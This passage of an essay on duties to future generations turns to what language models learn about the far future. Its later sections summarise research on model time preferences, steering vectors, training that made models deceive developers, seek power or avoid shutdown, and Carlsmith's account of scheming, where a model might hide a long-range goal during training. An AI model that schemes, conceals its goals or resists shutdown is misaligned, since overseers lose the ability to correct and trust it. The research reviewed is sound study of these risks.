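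In *Why Posterity Matters* (1995), Avner de-Shalit argues that communities extend through time. Their members share values and debate how to interpret them, even across generations, as Americans do when they argue with the framers of their constitution. They owe future members a fair share of resources, but as values change, the connection between generations weakens and so do these duties. De-Shalit thinks people owe the very remote future only what they owe any human being, such as not causing serious harm.

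This matches how many people feel, and it would make sense of a law that protects one nation's future generations. It is less helpful for deciding where to put nuclear waste. American rules require one underground store in New Mexico to contain its waste for 10,000 years. Anyone harmed by a leak near the end of that period will probably share no traditions with the people who buried the waste.

### Arguments that need no attachment

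Impartial arguments start from the person who is harmed. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The injury seems just as bad as if it had happened sooner, and it makes no difference whether the child and the person who left the glass speak the same language. Henry Sidgwick had already made the general point in 1874, writing that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness".

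Longtermism, a view that philosophers at Oxford named in 2017, develops this argument by counting how many people could be affected. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), consider a future in which humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. With ten billion lives in each of the next 10,000 centuries, there would be

10¹⁰ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁴

future people. If a project lowered the chance of early extinction by one in a billion, it would on average add 100,000 lives. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that the most important feature of many decisions today is their effect on the very long run.

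Critics object that nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities, or know whether a project will do more good than harm over a million years. Many people also think it is not wrong to fail to create a happy person. If they are right, the lives that extinction would prevent matter little. These objections are much weaker against Parfit's example, because someone will be walking in the wood whatever we do. Another difficulty is that large policies change who meets whom, and so which children are born. If a wasteful energy policy leads to a poorer world full of people who would otherwise never have existed, it is hard to say whom the policy has harmed. Parfit still thought such a policy was wrong, but he never found a fully satisfactory principle to explain why.

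A Haudenosaunee chief, a violinist and a longtermist may all want to keep a river clean for 300 years, but for different people. The chief has a duty to the future members of a nation. The violinist needs successors who value what she values. The longtermist cares equally about everyone who might drink the water, so only the longtermist's reason would be unaffected if every present tradition disappeared.

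### Does a cultural origin discredit the concern?

A sceptic could accept this whole history and use it against the teaching. The philosopher Guy Kahane set out the general form of such "debunking" arguments in 2011. Applied to duties to distant generations, the argument has four steps:

1. People believe in these duties because particular families, churches, schools and legislatures passed the belief on to them.
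2. This process would have spread the belief whether or not it was true.
3. If a belief comes from a process that does not track the truth, the people who hold it are not justified in doing so unless they have independent support for it.
4. So unless they have such support, people who believe in duties to distant generations are not justified in doing so.

Discovering where one's beliefs came from can be unsettling. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he and most of his fellow students at Oxford accepted a certain distinction in the theory of meaning, while most people who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Both groups knew the arguments on each side. Cohen suspected that he would have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard, and he thought this should trouble him. Someone who is certain that the unborn have rights, and who learned it from a teacher in Oslo, could similarly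 ask whether they would believe it if they had been taught elsewhere.

The first step is less secure than it looks, because the history of a phrase shows how people came to use it, and some of them may already have cared about distant generations. A sceptic might instead attribute this concern to evolution, perhaps by claiming that people hopeful about humanity's future had more children. But it is just as easy to invent a story in which evolution favoured people who ignored the distant future and looked after their own families. Without evidence that natural selection shaped beliefs about the far future, neither story does much to discredit them.

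The second step has more support. Drafters copied constitutional clauses to please donors, and a religious teaching can spread because believers have large families. Both can happen whether or not the teaching is true. Haudenosaunee chiefs and Burke arrived at similar duties, but both had institutions to preserve, which could explain the resemblance as well as the truth of those duties could.

The usual reply is that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is justified. Nearly everyone who believes Pythagoras's theorem learned it from a teacher, and many could not prove it. They are still justified, because the teaching goes back to people who could prove it and anyone can recheck the proof. Ethics has no such proofs, but people can check moral beliefs against each other, as in Parfit's example. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to leave glass where it will cut a child tomorrow,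 and it is hard to say why a later date should make it acceptable. A person who reasons like this has the independent support that the third step requires, even if she first heard the conclusion in church.

If the sceptic answers that culture or evolution also produced the belief about the child who is hurt tomorrow, the argument becomes a reason to doubt all of morality, including duties to neighbours, rather than duties to people in 2400 in particular.

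Indifference to the future has causes too. Natural selection favoured parents who fed their own children first, and politicians who want to win the next election have little reason to talk about the next century. If having such causes discredits a belief, it also discredits the belief that later people count for less. Someone who has never thought about the question may simply lack a belief about it, and so have nothing to defend. But a minister who chooses the cheaper container for nuclear waste because nobody alive will see it leak is relying on a view about how much later deaths matter.

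Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argued in 2012 that debunking favours impartial ethics. Evolution explains why people put their own relatives first, they say, but it is unlikely to have produced the belief that every person's good counts equally, so reason explains that belief better. But culture might explain it instead. Missionary religions benefited from teaching that strangers matter. The impartial case for posterity can also be traced through a line of teachers, from Sidgwick through Parfit to the Oxford philosophers who named longtermism.

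So the debunking argument may reduce confidence on both sides without showing that posterity does not matter. Suppose a woman was sure that a death in 2400 is as bad as one today, and the argument leaves her thinking it equally likely that a death in 2400 does not matter at all. If she weighs her choices by those odds, she will count a leak that kills ten people in 2400 as equal to one that kills five people now. Philosophers disagree about whether to treat moral uncertainty this way, but ignoring the leak altogether would require her to be certain of the sceptical view, and the debunking argument gives her no grounds for that certainty.

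The argument works better against the details of a teaching, especially details that suited whoever taught it. Landowners who claimed to be protecting an unborn son were also protecting their estates from confiscation. The number in the seventh-generation rule is open to doubt for a different reason. Its history may explain why people stop at seven, but gives no reason to think the eighth generation matters less.

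## What do language models learn from their corpus about the future?

Language models now learn about Burke's partnership, Parfit's broken glass and the seventh-generation rule, along with the arguments against them. Developers usually make a model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a corpus, an enormous collection of text written mostly by people. During post-training, developers train it further to behave in a particular way, for example as a helpful assistant.

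In pretraining, the model reads a passage and gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the actual next word a probability of p, its error is

−ln p

Suppose the passage is "We must leave a habitable planet to future" and the next word is "generations". A model that gave this word a probability of 0.9 has an error of 0.11, and one that gave it 0.01 has an error of 4.6. A program then adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of words.

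Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, whether or not the text is admirable. A model can learn as much about prediction from "After us, the flood", or from a company report that covers nothing beyond next quarter, as from anything in Burke. Pretraining therefore teaches a model what people tend to say in which circumstances, without directly teaching it to care about posterity or to ignore it, so the model should express a different attitude to the future when continuing a sermon than when continuing a sales memo.

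### Is a model an heir or a library?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are the same kind of technology as writing, print and internet search, because they give people access to what others have learned. They also compare models with markets. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know but leaves out most of the detail, and a model summarises a corpus in a similar way. Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the paper, defines a cultural technology in a blog post as one that changes how culture passes from one mind to another.

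This is a good argument for including models in the history of cultural transmission, but it doesn't show that they are heirs to it. On this view, a model resembles the book in which Parker printed the Great Law more than it resembles a young chief who memorised it. Asking whether it cares about the unborn would be like asking whether a library does. Writing in early 2025, Farrell and colleagues pointed out that people can also act on a changing world, revise their beliefs and set themselves new goals, and judged AI systems very far from doing this. Developers have since deployed models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the contrast is now less sharp. Besides, if an agent manages an endowment, its habits will affect future people whether or not it has a mind.

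Even if a language model learns from culture somewhat as a child does, a pretrained model has no kin and no body, and these differences matter for the rival accounts of human concern. If the mixed account is right about people, the model learns culture's directions without having the near motives they were meant to guide. It may still learn to produce the behaviour that goes with those motives, since its corpus contains many descriptions of grieving parents and frightened old men.

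Children also internalise norms with the help of people who punish and praise them. Pretraining penalises a model only for bad predictions. The model can learn, without facing any social penalty itself, that villagers would shun a man who felled a protected tree.

We should expect a language model's attitude to the future to depend more on its situation than a fifteenth-century parishioner's did, because the model learns from people who disagree. A child in Bristol at that time heard much the same about purgatory from nearly everyone, whereas a model reads Catholics who pay for Masses, Protestants who call them superstition and economists who explain both.

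### What the corpus leaves out

A corpus is a poor sample of how people treat the future, because people write down their ideals more readily than their lapses. It can include 81 national constitutions that mention future generations, but it is much less likely to include a memo in which a minister admits to choosing the cheaper container for nuclear waste because nobody alive would see it leak.

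Most of the text also comes from literate societies. For centuries chiefs passed on the Great Law by word of mouth, and foragers' thoughts about their grandchildren reach the corpus mainly through visiting anthropologists. Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' opinions reflect the demographic skew of their training data, as *Assert, don't describe* (2026) notes. Farrell and colleagues add that models are more accurate about what is common in the corpus than about what is rare. Models should therefore learn the seventh-generation rule, which campaigners have repeated for more than forty years, more easily than law 28, which does not specify a number of generations.

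Writing also preserves an institution's rules better than it preserves the pressure that made people follow them. A chantry deed may name the rival who would receive the property if the Masses stopped, but it doesn't record what the neighbours said when the priest missed one. A reader who knew only the deeds might think that the words "for ever" were enough to keep the Masses going.

These gaps probably make people look more far-sighted in the corpus than they are. But the corpus also contains a vast amount of advertising, financial news and gossip, in which the next century hardly appears, and nobody has compared the size of the two effects. Testing models directly is a better way to find out what they have learned.

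### Describing a value, stating it and acting on it

A model that correctly explains what a Haudenosaunee chief owes the unborn is describing a value, as any encyclopedia can. If it says that it cares about people in 2400, it is stating the value as its own. It acts on the value if, while running a town's water supply unsupervised, it spends money on pipes that will matter only after everyone now living in the town has died. People can also do any of these without the others, which is why the behaviour of Camping's followers was more informative than an opinion poll.

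It is hard to tell whether a language model is stating its own preferences or describing human ones. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a researcher asked a model how it had chosen between money now and money in a few weeks. The model replied that it had no preferences of its own and no use for money, and that it had recognised a standard test of patience and estimated where a typical person would switch between the two options. If so, its answers described human impatience. But its explanation was also a prediction of suitable text, so it is weak evidence of how the model reached its answers.

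### Are language models patient?

The most detailed measurements so far come from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), which gave several models a questionnaire that psychologists have used since the 1990s. It has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one after a delay. The table shows the discount rate, k, that best fits each set of answers, and what that rate implies under the hyperbolic formula.

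| Who answered | k per day | Value today of $100 due in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) | 0.0016 | $86 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 0.0016 | $86 |
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 0.0025 | $80 |
| People without an addiction | 0.013 | $43 |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | $29 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that, on these figures, models are several times as patient as people, but their follow-up test undermines that result. For each question, they varied the later sum, up to twenty times the immediate one, to find where the two Qwen models switched. For Qwen3-4B, the median k in this test was 0.018 and the mean 0.076, both higher than the human figure.

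When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, it showed a switching point on only 10 of the 27 questions. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, reasoning that money now could meet immediate needs. That choice implies a k of at least 2.7 per day, not far below the 3.5 of Camping's followers, who expected the world to end within a fortnight. In one case, its written reasoning favored $14 today, but it then chose $280 in 19 days.

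The original questionnaire was published in 1999, so the corpus probably contains its questions, along with advice on sensible saving. This may be why the models' answers looked patient until the questions used unfamiliar sums.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked the Qwen models to answer as a person addicted to heroin. On the standard questionnaire this raised k by about 1.6 times, roughly as it should. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing, it chose the later sum in 22 of 27 cases, explaining that delaying gratification might help with recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had $54 at once. The researchers suggest that it was drawing on writing about recovery, which praises self-control, rather than on the behaviour of people with this addiction, who are in fact less patient than others.

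The researchers also tested whether models can use a deadline. Thirty models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and some prompts gave a deadline for the results to count. With a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time. Several leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, always or almost always chose it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model they studied most closely, chose the ten-year option about half the time because it nearly always picked whichever option was listed first.

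Without a deadline, this model chose the ten-year option 96% of the time, Opus 4.7 94%, and GPT-5.4 88%. Even the smallest of the later sums, $100,000, is a return of about 18% a year on the $20,000, which few investors would turn down, so these choices are weak evidence of far-sightedness.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked a more basic question, which is whether models trade delay against reward in an orderly way at all. They offered choices between sums of up to $85, with delays of up to 180 days, and fitted the equation

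P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r))

Here P is the chance of choosing the later sum, d is the delay and r is the premium for waiting, as a fraction of the earlier sum. The model is indifferent when P is one half, which happens when

r = −(b₀ + b₁d) / b₂

Someone who dislikes waiting and likes money has a negative b₁ and a positive b₂, so the premium they require rises with the delay. Qwen3-4B's required premium fell as the delay grew, even with written reasoning. Most of the other models, from the Llama and Olmo families, also did not show the expected pattern. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, but its required premiums changed when Tak and colleagues turned its written reasoning on or off.

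Fitting software will produce a k for any set of answers, including those of a model with no stable way of weighing time. So it would be wrong to conclude from the table above that these models have inherited human patience or impatience. The smaller ones seem to have learned many remarks about waiting, and which remark shapes the answer depends on the wording of the question, the order of the options and the role the model is asked to play.

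### The time horizon inside a model

The answers may be erratic, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 represents time horizons internally in an orderly way. Such a model processes text through a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. When prompts mentioned different horizons, the numbers formed groups ordered from seconds to centuries. As the model went from processing the question to generating its reply, this gradation simplified to a division between short-term and long-term.

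To find out which parts of the model affected its choice, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts with different horizons, copied the activity of one component from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. Using several methods, they found evidence that layers 17 to 35 mattered, especially a component in layer 24 that moves information between words.

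The researchers then tried to change the model's preference by adding a "steering vector" to its internal activity. This is a fixed list of numbers, built by comparing the activity that goes with long-term answers to the activity that goes with short-term ones. At the most effective setting, the log-odds of preferring a long-term answer rose from 0.17 to 1.39, which means the odds more than tripled. Stronger steering made the writing worse. The vector worked best in layers 19 to 22, although the researchers could read the time horizon most accurately in layer 26, so the layer that represents something most clearly is not always the one where it affects a choice.

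Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, got larger effects in a bigger model, Qwen3-32B. Shenk also worked on the earlier study. They built their vector from questions that didn't involve choosing between sums of money, such as whether a plan should consider the next 30 days or the next ten years. They then asked the model whether a user should take one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. Without steering, the break-even amount for giving up $100 now was about $267, averaged over the delays. It rose to $834 with a strong push towards the short term and fell to $112 with an equally strong push towards the long term. At a delay of ten years, the break-even amounts under the two pushes differed more than 56-fold. Random vectors of the same size had smaller and inconsistent effects.

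Mráz and Shenk warn that their vector may represent more than time, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent. A moderate push towards the long term slightly improved the model's travel plans, which suggests that the vector affects more than opinions about money.

These experiments show that the models have learned to represent long horizons, which is part of the capacity to think about the far future. People needed an unlimited system of numerals for this, and a model learns one from the corpus. But researchers' ability to lengthen or shorten a model's time horizon does not show what set that horizon in the first place. A model that recommends waiting ten years for money may also still give no weight to people who are not yet born.

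A test of whether language models have learned concern for future generations would have to mention those generations. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses Q-sorts, in which the respondent ranks a large set of statements against one another. One of them is that people should feel "some moral concern for future generations who cannot speak for themselves". Ranking is more demanding than agreeing, because a respondent can't put everything at the top. Still, a high rank would show only that a model states the value, and the word "some" makes the statement easy to accept.

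### What happens when researchers change the corpus?

Researchers can train similar models on different texts, which is close to bringing up the same child twice with different books. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable settings and a corpus of about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

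The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. These documents made up about 1% of the corpus. In one set the AI acted as its developers intended, and in the other it deceived them, sought power or avoided being shut down. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one, meaning the one its developers would not want.

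| Corpus | Misaligned choices in scenarios that the invented documents covered | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had much more effect than bad ones, and more than removing the subject. The effect persisted after all four models went through identical post-training. When the models were then told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one that had read good examples made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. Adding the examples only in the last tenth of pretraining achieved most of the benefit.

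This is the best evidence that a model's corpus shapes its dispositions as well as its knowledge, because the models differed in little except their training text. It is limited as evidence about action, because the models were small and choosing between two written options is closer to stating a value than to acting on it. Tice and colleagues say they measured propensities, not the ability to carry them out.

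The scenarios were about AI behaviour rather than posterity, but one is closely related. In it, a model designing its successor must choose whether to make the successor loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own values. English landowners faced a similar temptation when they drew up settlements for their heirs. The same method could test far-future concern directly if researchers added documents in which AI systems protect people living centuries from now, then checked whether models sided with such people when doing so went against the user's interests.

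Models can also pick up attitudes that the text never states. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments that trained existing models on a few thousand short stories about people. In one set of stories, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narrator's descriptions of body language suggested that the character disliked the task. After training on these stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks when offered an alternative. In another experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helpful person who responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. GPT-4.1 then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user was rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. This test comes closer to measuring action than a question about the model's values would, because the model was giving advice on matters such as medicine and home safety.

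The models adopted more traits from helpful, polite characters than from dismissive ones, and more from people with ties to universities such as Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical people at less famous ones. *Story Imprinting* explains this by the characters' resemblance to the assistant the model has learned to play, though it also looks like the human habit of copying people with prestige. If models adopt beliefs about posterity in the same way, educated people who write politely about the subject may influence models more than their share of the corpus would suggest.

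The style of writing seems to matter too. In experiments on animal welfare, *Assert, don't describe* found that moralised text shifted a model's reasoning more than concrete descriptions of the same scenes. Parfit's example of broken glass left in a wood might therefore teach a model less than a plain statement that later people count equally. This effect would also strengthen the bias towards stated ideals, because declarations and preambles consist almost entirely of moral assertions.

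### Post-training as schooling

Post-training is the stage of a model's training that most resembles school. Developers choose what to teach, grade the model's answers and correct its mistakes, which provides some of the approval and disapproval that pretraining lacks. In the terms used for human cultural transmission, this is oblique transmission from an institution to a learner.

Post-training can change how a model responds in tests of patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 of the same size. As the deadline in the investment task lengthened from six months to five years, the original Qwen3-4B went from choosing the ten-year option 14% of the time to 92%. That option was always wrong, because the money would arrive after the deadline, but the model's choices changed gradually as the deadline lengthened. The later version, which developers had specialised to answer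 without written reasoning, lost this gradual response. Both versions had been through post-training, so the comparison can't show what pretraining alone had taught them.

Later training can also weaken values that a model learned earlier. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studied models that had learned compassionate values from documents added near the end of pretraining. Models then trained on general helpfulness did worse at moral reasoning in English than those then trained on computer code. Developers who gave a model some concern for future generations could therefore weaken that concern by later training the model to be helpful to its users.

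It is not yet clear whether training on documents or on examples of good answers is the better way to instil a value. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares the two methods for concern about animals, but one model was trained on about 5.1 million relevant tokens of documents and the other on about 190,000 tokens of examples. Any difference between the models could reflect the amount of training as much as the method.

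The best-known published curriculum for a language model is the constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses in training them. Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing as well as what they want now, which teaches something like patience on another person's behalf. Its guidance on the world's long-run future is mostly about irreversible mistakes. Anthropic says that humanity does not have to get everything about the arrival of powerful AI right, but must avoid errors it cannot recover from. It tells Claude to give extra weight to hard-to-reverse harms, including attempts by a small group to seize lasting power.

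Anthropic also says that, for now, Claude should generally put safety ahead of its other values. Safety here means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Anthropic gives this priority to safety because training is imperfect and may have left a model with mistaken beliefs or bad values without anyone noticing, including the model.

In this respect the constitution is closer to the Great Law, which provides for amendment, than to the chantry deeds. Chantry founders such as Roger Holme fixed the details for ever, whereas Anthropic mainly wants later people to remain able to change course. This is sensible advice for anyone who cares about the people of 2400 and doubts their own judgement, but someone who cared only about the next thirty years could give it too, so it does not by itself teach concern for the far future.

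Anthropic also explains its reasons instead of only listing rules, hoping that Claude will apply them to cases nobody foresaw. A model could still learn to recite the reasons without acting on them, the reverse of the cooks who added ash to their corn meal without knowing why. Claude's constitution shows what Anthropic is trying to teach but not how Claude behaves, just as the clauses in national constitutions show what drafters wanted to be seen promising but not what governments did.

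To find out whether the lesson affects what models do, researchers would have to give agents real tasks that conflict with the interests of people in the distant future. An agent might manage a forest for an owner who wants timber income this year, when felling fewer trees would cost the owner a little and preserve the soil for centuries. The instructions would not mention future generations, and researchers would compare versions of the same model with and without the relevant documents or lessons. The agent should also have no sign that it is being tested, for the same reason that Alan and Ertac had their pupils choose anonymously. Even then, an agent that preserved the soil might only be following a habit learned from forestry manuals. If it changed its plan after learning that nobody would live in the valley after 2200, that would be stronger evidence that its goal concerned future people.

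## Does the human case show that short-horizon training can produce long-horizon goals?

Developers could train a forest-managing agent on hour-long tasks and score it only on what happens in that hour. If the agent still came to care about the forest's soil in 2200, its goal would extend far beyond anything that had affected its training. Some researchers think this could happen, partly because something similar seems to have happened to people. Natural selection favoured those who left more descendants, yet some people worry about where nuclear waste will be in 10,000 years.

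### Episodes and goals that outlast them

Training directly rewards or penalises a model for what happens within a period called an episode. A beyond-episode goal is a goal about what happens after that period. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) discusses such goals because he wants to know whether a model might behave well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. A model without beyond-episode goals would have no reason to scheme. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat more capable than people, pursues goals coherently, understands that it is in training, and has learned by the standard methods of the time. That estimate depends on several conditions besides beyond-episode goals.

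A beyond-episode goal doesn't have to be about the far future. If an episode lasts five minutes, wanting more reward tomorrow and wanting clean rivers in 2400 are both beyond-episode goals. Only the second could be concern for the far future, and only if the model wants the rivers clean for the sake of whoever will live there.

Developers can also misjudge how long an episode is. Carlsmith describes an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Developers who think of each day as a separate episode will expect the agent to take the point, and some simple learning methods do produce that behaviour. But David Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that another method, Q-learning, sometimes produces an agent that gives the points away almost 90% of the time. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the average reward that has gone with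 it. An agent that usually gives has more days that begin with a gift, so giving gets a higher estimated value. In that case the training itself rewarded looking past the day. The length of training still sets an upper limit, since training that runs from January to July cannot reward or penalise anything for results that take more than six months to appear.

### Would such goals arise by default?

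Carlsmith's basic argument for expecting beyond-episode goals is that goals do not usually come with a time limit. If developers give a model five minutes to solve a maths problem, it may simply learn to want the problem solved, and it may still want this after the five minutes are up. A model may also measure time in words or keystrokes instead of minutes, so it could learn to finish a task within 100 keystrokes without learning to disregard what happens next week.

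On the other hand, nothing in training directly pushes the model towards goals that extend beyond the episode, and training will penalise it whenever it gives up reward now to pursue them. If a model has five minutes to work on a problem and spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within the next century, it will score badly. Developers can add to this pressure. For example, they can offer a model that collects gold coins the chance to give up some now for more after the episode, and penalise it if it accepts. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Afterwards, a model with the long-term goal of collecting coins might take the coins now to hide that goal.

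How strongly training works against a long-range goal depends on how often the goal costs anything. Suppose a model has to choose between reward and later results in a share q of its episodes, and gives up an amount c of reward each time. The goal then lowers its average reward by

q × c

Training could easily fail to remove a goal about the people of 2400, because few coding problems or customer complaints offer an opportunity to help them. If one episode in 10,000 makes the model choose between that goal and its reward, and the model gives up a tenth of its reward in that episode, its average loss is one part in 100,000.

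Carlsmith suggests that a model trained on longer episodes, such as month-long tasks, might form long-range goals more readily because it would get more practice thinking about distant results. But month-long tasks would not reward the model for caring about the year 2400 any more than five-minute tasks would.

Researchers have added to these arguments since 2023 without settling the question. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that very different motives can earn the same reward. A model may want the reward itself, or it may want something in the distant future and do well in training as a way to get it. Or it may have a set of narrow habits that happen to score well. If models with these different motives behave alike in training, their behaviour there can't reveal how far ahead their goals extend. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*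 acknowledges that this theory leaves out what might happen when a model reflects on its own motives.

Some people have adopted very long-range goals by thinking hard about ethics. Carlsmith mentions such reflection as a way a model could turn a mix of impulses into a goal for all time, but he warns against relying on it as evidence. Many people never reflect in this way and still do difficult work, and those who do often choose short-term goals.

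*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* considers only models that want reward for its own sake. It gives a 55% chance that such a model would care only about reward in the current episode, and a 45% chance that it would also care about reward in other episodes. These figures are not comparable with Carlsmith's 25%, because they are conditional on the model wanting reward. They are also little evidence about concern for the far future, since the other episodes may take place within hours of the current one.

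### The analogy with natural selection

The argument from the human case has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured genes for their success in reproducing over a few generations.
2. Some people nevertheless care about what will happen centuries from now.
3. So a process that rewards only near results can produce minds with distant goals.
4. Training on short episodes is a process of this kind.
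5. So training on short episodes may produce models whose goals have no time limit.

Carlsmith gives a version in which people care about the next trillion years. Life on Earth has been evolving for only a few billion years, so evolution cannot have favoured anyone for results that take a trillion years to appear.

The first step is less secure when the argument is about centuries, because selection has had plenty of time to act on results that took 400 years to appear. If a founder's rule about sharing did leave her with more descendants in the tenth generation, as Palmer and colleagues suppose, that result fell within the episode over which selection acted. The trillion-year version of the argument avoids this problem. But far fewer people care about such distant times, and those who do have usually learned about them from cosmology and philosophy, so culture plays a larger part in explaining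 their concern.

The fourth step is also open to dispute. Natural selection shaped the human brain, including what it finds rewarding, and each brain then learned from its own experience. On this view, selection resembles researchers designing learning methods, while a model's training resembles one person's lifetime. The lifetime comparison may help the argument, since rewards within a lifetime come even sooner. For example, a child who is praised or scolded within seconds may grow up to care about the next century.

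### If culture supplied the long reach

The mixed account holds that traditions extended parents' love to people living centuries later. If so, humans are not an example of a short-horizon process producing long-horizon goals by itself. Few Europeans worried about human extinction until they learned from fossils that whole species die out. The people who then began to worry can hardly have differed much genetically from their grandparents, but they could learn things from others that their grandparents could not.

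Cultural selection may also have worked over longer periods. A tradition that lasts for centuries competes with others throughout that time, and people may keep or abandon it because of results that took longer than any one believer's lifetime to appear. If so, the human case combines a fairly short-range process with a longer one, and training on short episodes resembles only the short-range process.

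The reply to this objection is that selection produced people who could adopt goals about the far future, and did not remove that ability. Learning from others is extremely useful, even when nobody can explain the lesson, as with the cooks who added ash to their corn meal. A goal about distant centuries rarely leaves a person with many fewer children. Someone can plant oaks or campaign about nuclear waste and still raise a large family. Selection against the ability to learn such goals would have brought little reproductive benefit, and it might have damaged people's ability to learn other things.

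This reply preserves the analogy but weakens its conclusion. It shows that a process with short-term rewards can allow long-term goals that come from elsewhere, but it gives no reason to expect a learner to develop such goals when nobody offers them.

People also often seem to teach such goals on purpose. A school that praises a child today for caring about later generations is using a quick reward to instil a long-term goal. Carlsmith imagines developers doing much the same. If they want a model to increase a company's profits over the next year, they can't wait a year to score each attempt, so they reward actions they think will raise profits later. This training might give the model the goal of raising those profits, or it might only teach the model to please whoever scores it, like a pupil who says what the teacher wants to hear.

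Even successful teaching could give a model the wrong goal. If a plan looks good for profits in three years but also does harm that nobody can yet see, the developers would still reward the model for it. The human case is therefore better evidence that teachers can use short-term rewards to produce long-term goals than that such goals will arise by accident.

### Could the corpus supply the goals?

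Culture weakens the analogy with natural selection but strengthens the argument that a language model could get long-range goals from its training text. The model is trained on text about people's long-range goals before its first episode, so it could already have such a goal and keep it if training on short episodes doesn't remove it.

An experiment with much simpler agents shows how a goal can survive in this way. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores an agent's actions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They then trained most of the agents to reach a different object. Finally, they put all 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each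 agent reached first.

The agents trained in two stages still tended to favour the shape or colour of their first object, even when the second stage had not rewarded it. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value that feature more, and the second object's other feature less, than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young's second stage seldom gave the agents a reason to abandon an old preference, because the first object was no longer there. Most short tasks would similarly give an agent little reason to abandon a goal about the year 2400. But a preference for red crosses is much simpler than a goal about distant people, and the mazes did not test how far ahead an agent looked.

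There is evidence that values learned during pretraining can affect a language model's behavior more strongly than values added later. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments, written by another model to express a chosen set of values, into about a tenth of the documents in a corpus. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another only near the end, and both then had the same post-training. The model trained on them throughout followed the values more closely and chose risky actions less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. The difference in these dilemmas was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 between two smaller models trained on less text.

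This differs from the result of Tice and colleagues, who got most of the benefit of adding examples of well-behaved AI by adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining. Timing may matter less when the added documents closely resemble the test. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, in which further training quickly erased behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining was much harder to remove.

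The corpus might also extend the time horizon of a model's goals by influencing what the model regards as itself. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* notes that people usually refer to an AI by its model name, as though all its copies were one individual. A model that thinks of itself this way may care what happens to the other copies after its own episode ends. This would be a beyond-episode goal, though it is closer to a wish to outlast oneself than to concern for posterity.

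### Knowing a value and holding it

The corpus argument depends on a model acquiring long-range goals, but pretraining rewards the model only for predicting what people write about such goals. A model could learn to reproduce every argument for protecting people in the year 2400 without acquiring any goal that concerns them.

Minder and colleagues found that post-training has to connect the assistant to the values in the corpus. The benefits shrank when they used ordinary conversations for post-training instead of conversations that matched the inserted comments. Concern for posterity may likewise remain one of many attitudes the model can imitate, unless later training makes it part of how the assistant behaves. Developers might do this by accident, for example by rewarding answers that sound thoughtful.

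### What later reinforcement could change

Even a value that the model has adopted may not survive later training. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse a simple learner that has to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. People first reward it for following the rule n times in a given situation. Later training then rewards it for completing the task m times instead. If the learner remembers everything and starts with no preference, the chance that it will break the rule is

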